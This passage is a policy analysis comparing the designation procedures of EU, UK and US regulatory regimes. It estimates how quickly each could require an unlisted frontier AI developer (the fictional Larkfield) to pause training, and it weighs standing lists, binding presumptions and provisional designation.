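Under most of these regimes, a company gets a hearing before the decision to list it. Banks get no hearing, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic its reasons only after the company had sued. Holding the hearing first delays the duties that come with listing, but if it comes later, a wrongly listed company has to meet those duties in the meantime.

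The DMA's early hearing has two stages. A company that secures an investigation in the first can raise wider questions in the second, such as whether its services form an ecosystem, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek*. The first stage matters most for delay because it decides whether there is an investigation. ByteDance told the Court of Justice that the Commission should have opened one for TikTok. It argued that Article 3(5) contains two legal tests, and that the stricter wording about "exceptional" circumstances does not apply to opening an investigation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket Everyone Looks Small*. If designation required an AI developer to stop training, the choice of test would decide whether it could train for another five months.

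Meta used both late routes. It challenged the listing of Messenger and Marketplace in the EU's General Court. The Commission had treated them as services distinct from Facebook and measured each individually against the thresholds. The court left Messenger on the list, as kanzlei.biz's *EuG* reports. The Commission removed Marketplace after Meta asked it to reconsider, a process that took 13 months.

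European courts have sided with the Commission against Amazon, Zalando, ByteDance and Meta (over Messenger). In the United States, MetLife and Anthropic each won before a district judge, although Anthropic then lost its other case on appeal. Six companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense, because a company that challenges a user count has few arguments left if the count is right. Neither US law gave officials a number to rely on, so MetLife could challenge FSOC's reasoning and Anthropic could challenge the department's motives.

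### Formulas and judgement

| Regime | How it chooses | Named | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global bank list | Formula | 29 banks in 2026 | 2 in 2023, none since |
| DSA | User count | 28 services | 1 by November 2025 |
| DMA | Numbers, then rebuttal | 7 companies | 1 service, no company |
| DORA | Thresholds, then judgement | 19 suppliers | None; no second list yet |
| UK critical third parties | Judgement | 9 suppliers | None |
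| UK strategic market status | Judgement | 2 companies | None |
| FSOC | Judgement | 4 companies | 4 companies |

The Commission designated the DMA's seventh company, the travel business Booking Holdings, in a second wave, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025).

The lists based on formulas are longer and steadier than FSOC's, which is empty. FSOC's reliance on judgement explains at most part of this difference. GE Capital left because it had shrunk, and MetLife left because of a court ruling. Only the exits of AIG and Prudential, which FSOC voted to remove after a change of administration, count against judgement. The British lists also rely on judgement and no firm has left them, though the oldest designation on either is barely a year old.

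A formula also leaves officials to judge where to set the cut-off and what to count. Wolters Kluwer's *The Requisite Legal Standard of the DMA's Designation Process* says the DMA's first decisions looked "quasi-automatic", but goes on to examine the Commission's discretion in making them. In Meta's case, for example, the Commission has to draw the line between Facebook and Marketplace before it can count the users of either.

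### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a precise command a rule and a vague one a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance. Standards cost more afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges their actions. He adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can cheaply find out beforehand what it requires.

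The first half of the argument depends on the number of cases. If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds (*R* − *S*) ÷ (*s* − *r*). In an invented example, the rule costs €4 million to write and €20,000 to apply, while the standard costs €500,000 to write and €1 million to apply. The break-even point is about 3.6 cases, so the rule is cheaper overall from the fourth case.

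The Basel Committee scores at least 75 banks a year for its list with no hearings, but it took from 2024 to October 2026 to settle its amendments against window dressing. Congress could write a list of factors for FSOC without working out any thresholds, but FSOC then took 17 months to designate MetLife and lost in court 15 months later.

FSOC's record shows that a standard's content can change between cases, a drawback the formula doesn't account for. The proposal in FSOC (2026) would be the third rewrite of the guidance since 2012, but it would leave the procedural rules unchanged. So an insurer can look up how FSOC would hear its case, but it can't be sure what test FSOC will apply when it does.

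Designating ChatGPT under the DSA took ten months even though the act's threshold is a simple rule, probably because the term "search engine" works like a standard when the product is new. The DMA also has numerical thresholds, yet months before the first designations, Bruegel's *The difficulty of designating gatekeepers under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) asked the Commission to be more precise and transparent about gatekeepers.

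Vague terms become clearer as decisions build up. *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (2025) traces how the Commission's decisions and the first court judgment have clarified the DMA's text. That clarification required decisions on dozens of services. With only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, an AI authority would rarely have to decide a close case, so its standard could stay vague for years.

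The small number of developers also weakens the cost argument for a rule. Most would obviously qualify, so perhaps three a year would need careful review. At the invented prices, reviewing those three under a standard would cost €3 million. If the technology moved so fast that lawmakers had to rewrite the rule every year, the rule would cost more than €4 million. On cost alone, the choice for AI is close.

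Kaplow's point about conduct is the stronger reason to prefer a rule here. Under a standard, a developer that heard of a rival's dangerous finding would ask its lawyers whether the pause applied to it, and would probably keep training until an official said so. Under a rule, it could check whether it met a numerical threshold. The drawback is that companies would also know exactly how to stay below the threshold, as banks do each December.

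The Pentagon's label seems to be an exception to the pattern because officials applied a very vague standard within days, but two courts still had to work out afterwards what the standard meant.

### A report on day 0

Suppose a developer reports on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has crossed a danger threshold, and the law requires its rivals to stop. Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, is a rival that no authority has listed.

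In this hypothetical, Larkfield first meets each regime's test on that day, and the authority starts at once and takes the time the rules or its own practice allow. Larkfield must stop when the regime's ordinary duties would begin, although none of these regimes actually imposes a pause. The dates therefore measure only how fast each procedure could reach a new company.

| Regime | Steps after day 0 | Larkfield must stop | Days |
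|---|---|---|---|
| New York register | None; the definition applies by itself | 1 March 2027 | 0 |
| AI Act, above 10²⁵ FLOP | None; the Commission should hear within 2 weeks | 1 March 2027 | 0 |
| US supply chain risk label | 8 days, as for Anthropic | 9 March 2027 | 8 |
| FSOC | 120 days from a proposal on day 0 | 29 June 2027 | 120 |
| DSA | 10 working days to reply, 4 months to comply | 15 July 2027 | 136 |
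| UK critical third parties | 3 months to reply, 3 to decide | 1 September 2027 | 184 |
| DORA | Next yearly list, if it comes in November | November 2027 | about 260 |
| UK strategic market status | 9 months, then separate conduct requirements | After 1 December 2027 | over 275 |
| DMA, above the numbers | 2 months, 45 working days, 6 months | Early January 2028 | about 310 |
| DMA, below the numbers | 12 months, 6 months | 1 September 2028 | 550 |
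| Global bank list | Figures for end of 2027, list in November 2028, capital in 2030 | 1 January 2030 | 1,037 |

The zero for New York is based on the assumption that Larkfield's revenue passed $500 million in 2026. If it passes only in 2027, the date is 1 January 2028. Both zeros also refer to the date when the law legally applies. Larkfield's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether it applied, and if they were wrong, an official might not find out for months.

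Several of the other dates are optimistic. The FSOC date assumes that FSOC has finished its analysis before day 0. If the analysis took as long as it did for MetLife, the date would be August 2028, and the Federal Reserve would still have to write the rules Larkfield would follow. If the Commission took as long over Larkfield as it did over ChatGPT, the DSA date would be May 2028.

Under the DMA, the six months a new gatekeeper has to comply make up more than half of the 310 days. The Commission would decide around 5 July 2027. A successful first-stage rebuttal would add five months of investigation and push the compliance deadline to early June 2028, about 460 days after the report.

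### Listing Larkfield in advance

A standing list would move every date in the table back to 1 March, because the authority would have heard Larkfield's arguments months earlier. Any preparation Larkfield needed, such as planning how to shut down a training run safely, could also happen before the report.

The objection is that the list would be out of date when it was needed. An authority that reviewed its names each November would not list a developer that caught up in February until the following November. Categories can also become outdated. Under Article 19 of the DMA, the Commission has 18 months to investigate and report on whether to add a new type of service, such as AI models, and it can then only propose a change in the law.

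A two-week notification duty like the AI Act's would resolve much of this. The authority could add developers to the list between its yearly reviews, often before training began, because developers reserve computing capacity early. If the list's only purpose were a pause, the authority could also list companies more freely, because a listed company would have no duties until somebody reported a danger. No notification threshold would catch a developer that reached the frontier with far less computing than its rivals.

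### Stopping while the rebuttal is pending

Another remedy is a presumption that binds a company from the day it crosses the threshold, regardless of any rebuttal it has submitted. This would move Larkfield's date under the DMA from early January 2028 to day 0. It would also remove the company's reason to prolong the argument, which exists when an investigation postpones its duties.

The Commission thinks the AI Act already works this way, but this is not stated in Article 52. Under Article 52(3), a model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk once the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, so Larkfield could claim that it had no extra duties before the rejection. The Commission would probably win by citing Article 51, which classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition. Lawmakers writing a pause could prevent this dispute with one sentence stating when the duties begin.

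This remedy would sometimes halt training at a company that should not be designated. In the DMA's first round, the Commission designated 22 services and accepted rebuttals for seven others, about one in four of the 29. Had the presumption been binding, three of the seven would have complied needlessly for two months and the other four for seven months. A seven-month halt to training would burden an AI developer far more than following gatekeeper rules for the same period.

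A wrongly paused developer would not fall behind rivals that had also paused, and it would keep the income from its existing models if the pause covered only training. But it would still be paying for idle computers and for researchers with nothing to train. A short deadline for the authority's answer would limit that cost, though the AI Act sets no deadline. Even the DMA's deadline of 45 working days could leave a developer waiting nine weeks.

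### Naming first and hearing afterwards

With a provisional designation, the authority would name Larkfield immediately and hear its arguments later. FSOC has this power in emergencies. If its members voted on 1 March, they would have to notify Larkfield by 2 March, and the hearing would follow. The DMA's emergency power would not help, because Article 24 allows urgent orders only against a company that is already a gatekeeper.

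Officials could abuse provisional designation to punish a critic, as Judge Lin found the government had punished Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by allowing provisional designation only after another developer's report, and only for companies above a published numerical threshold. They could also make it expire unless a different body confirmed it.

The length of that expiry period is hard to choose. After the Pentagon's letter, Anthropic waited 22 days for one court to block the designation under the first law, and 35 days for the other court to refuse to suspend the designation under the second. A provisional designation that lapsed after 30 days would have ended before the second court ruled, which protects the company well. But FSOC's ordinary procedure can take 120 days from proposal to decision, so Larkfield could resume training for up to 90 days while the danger remained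 and its listed rivals stayed stopped. A 120-day term would close that gap, but a company that officials had named out of spite would lose four months of work.

These limits also don't stop officials from leaving a developer they favor off the list, and a lawsuit over the omission, like Opera's, would come too late.
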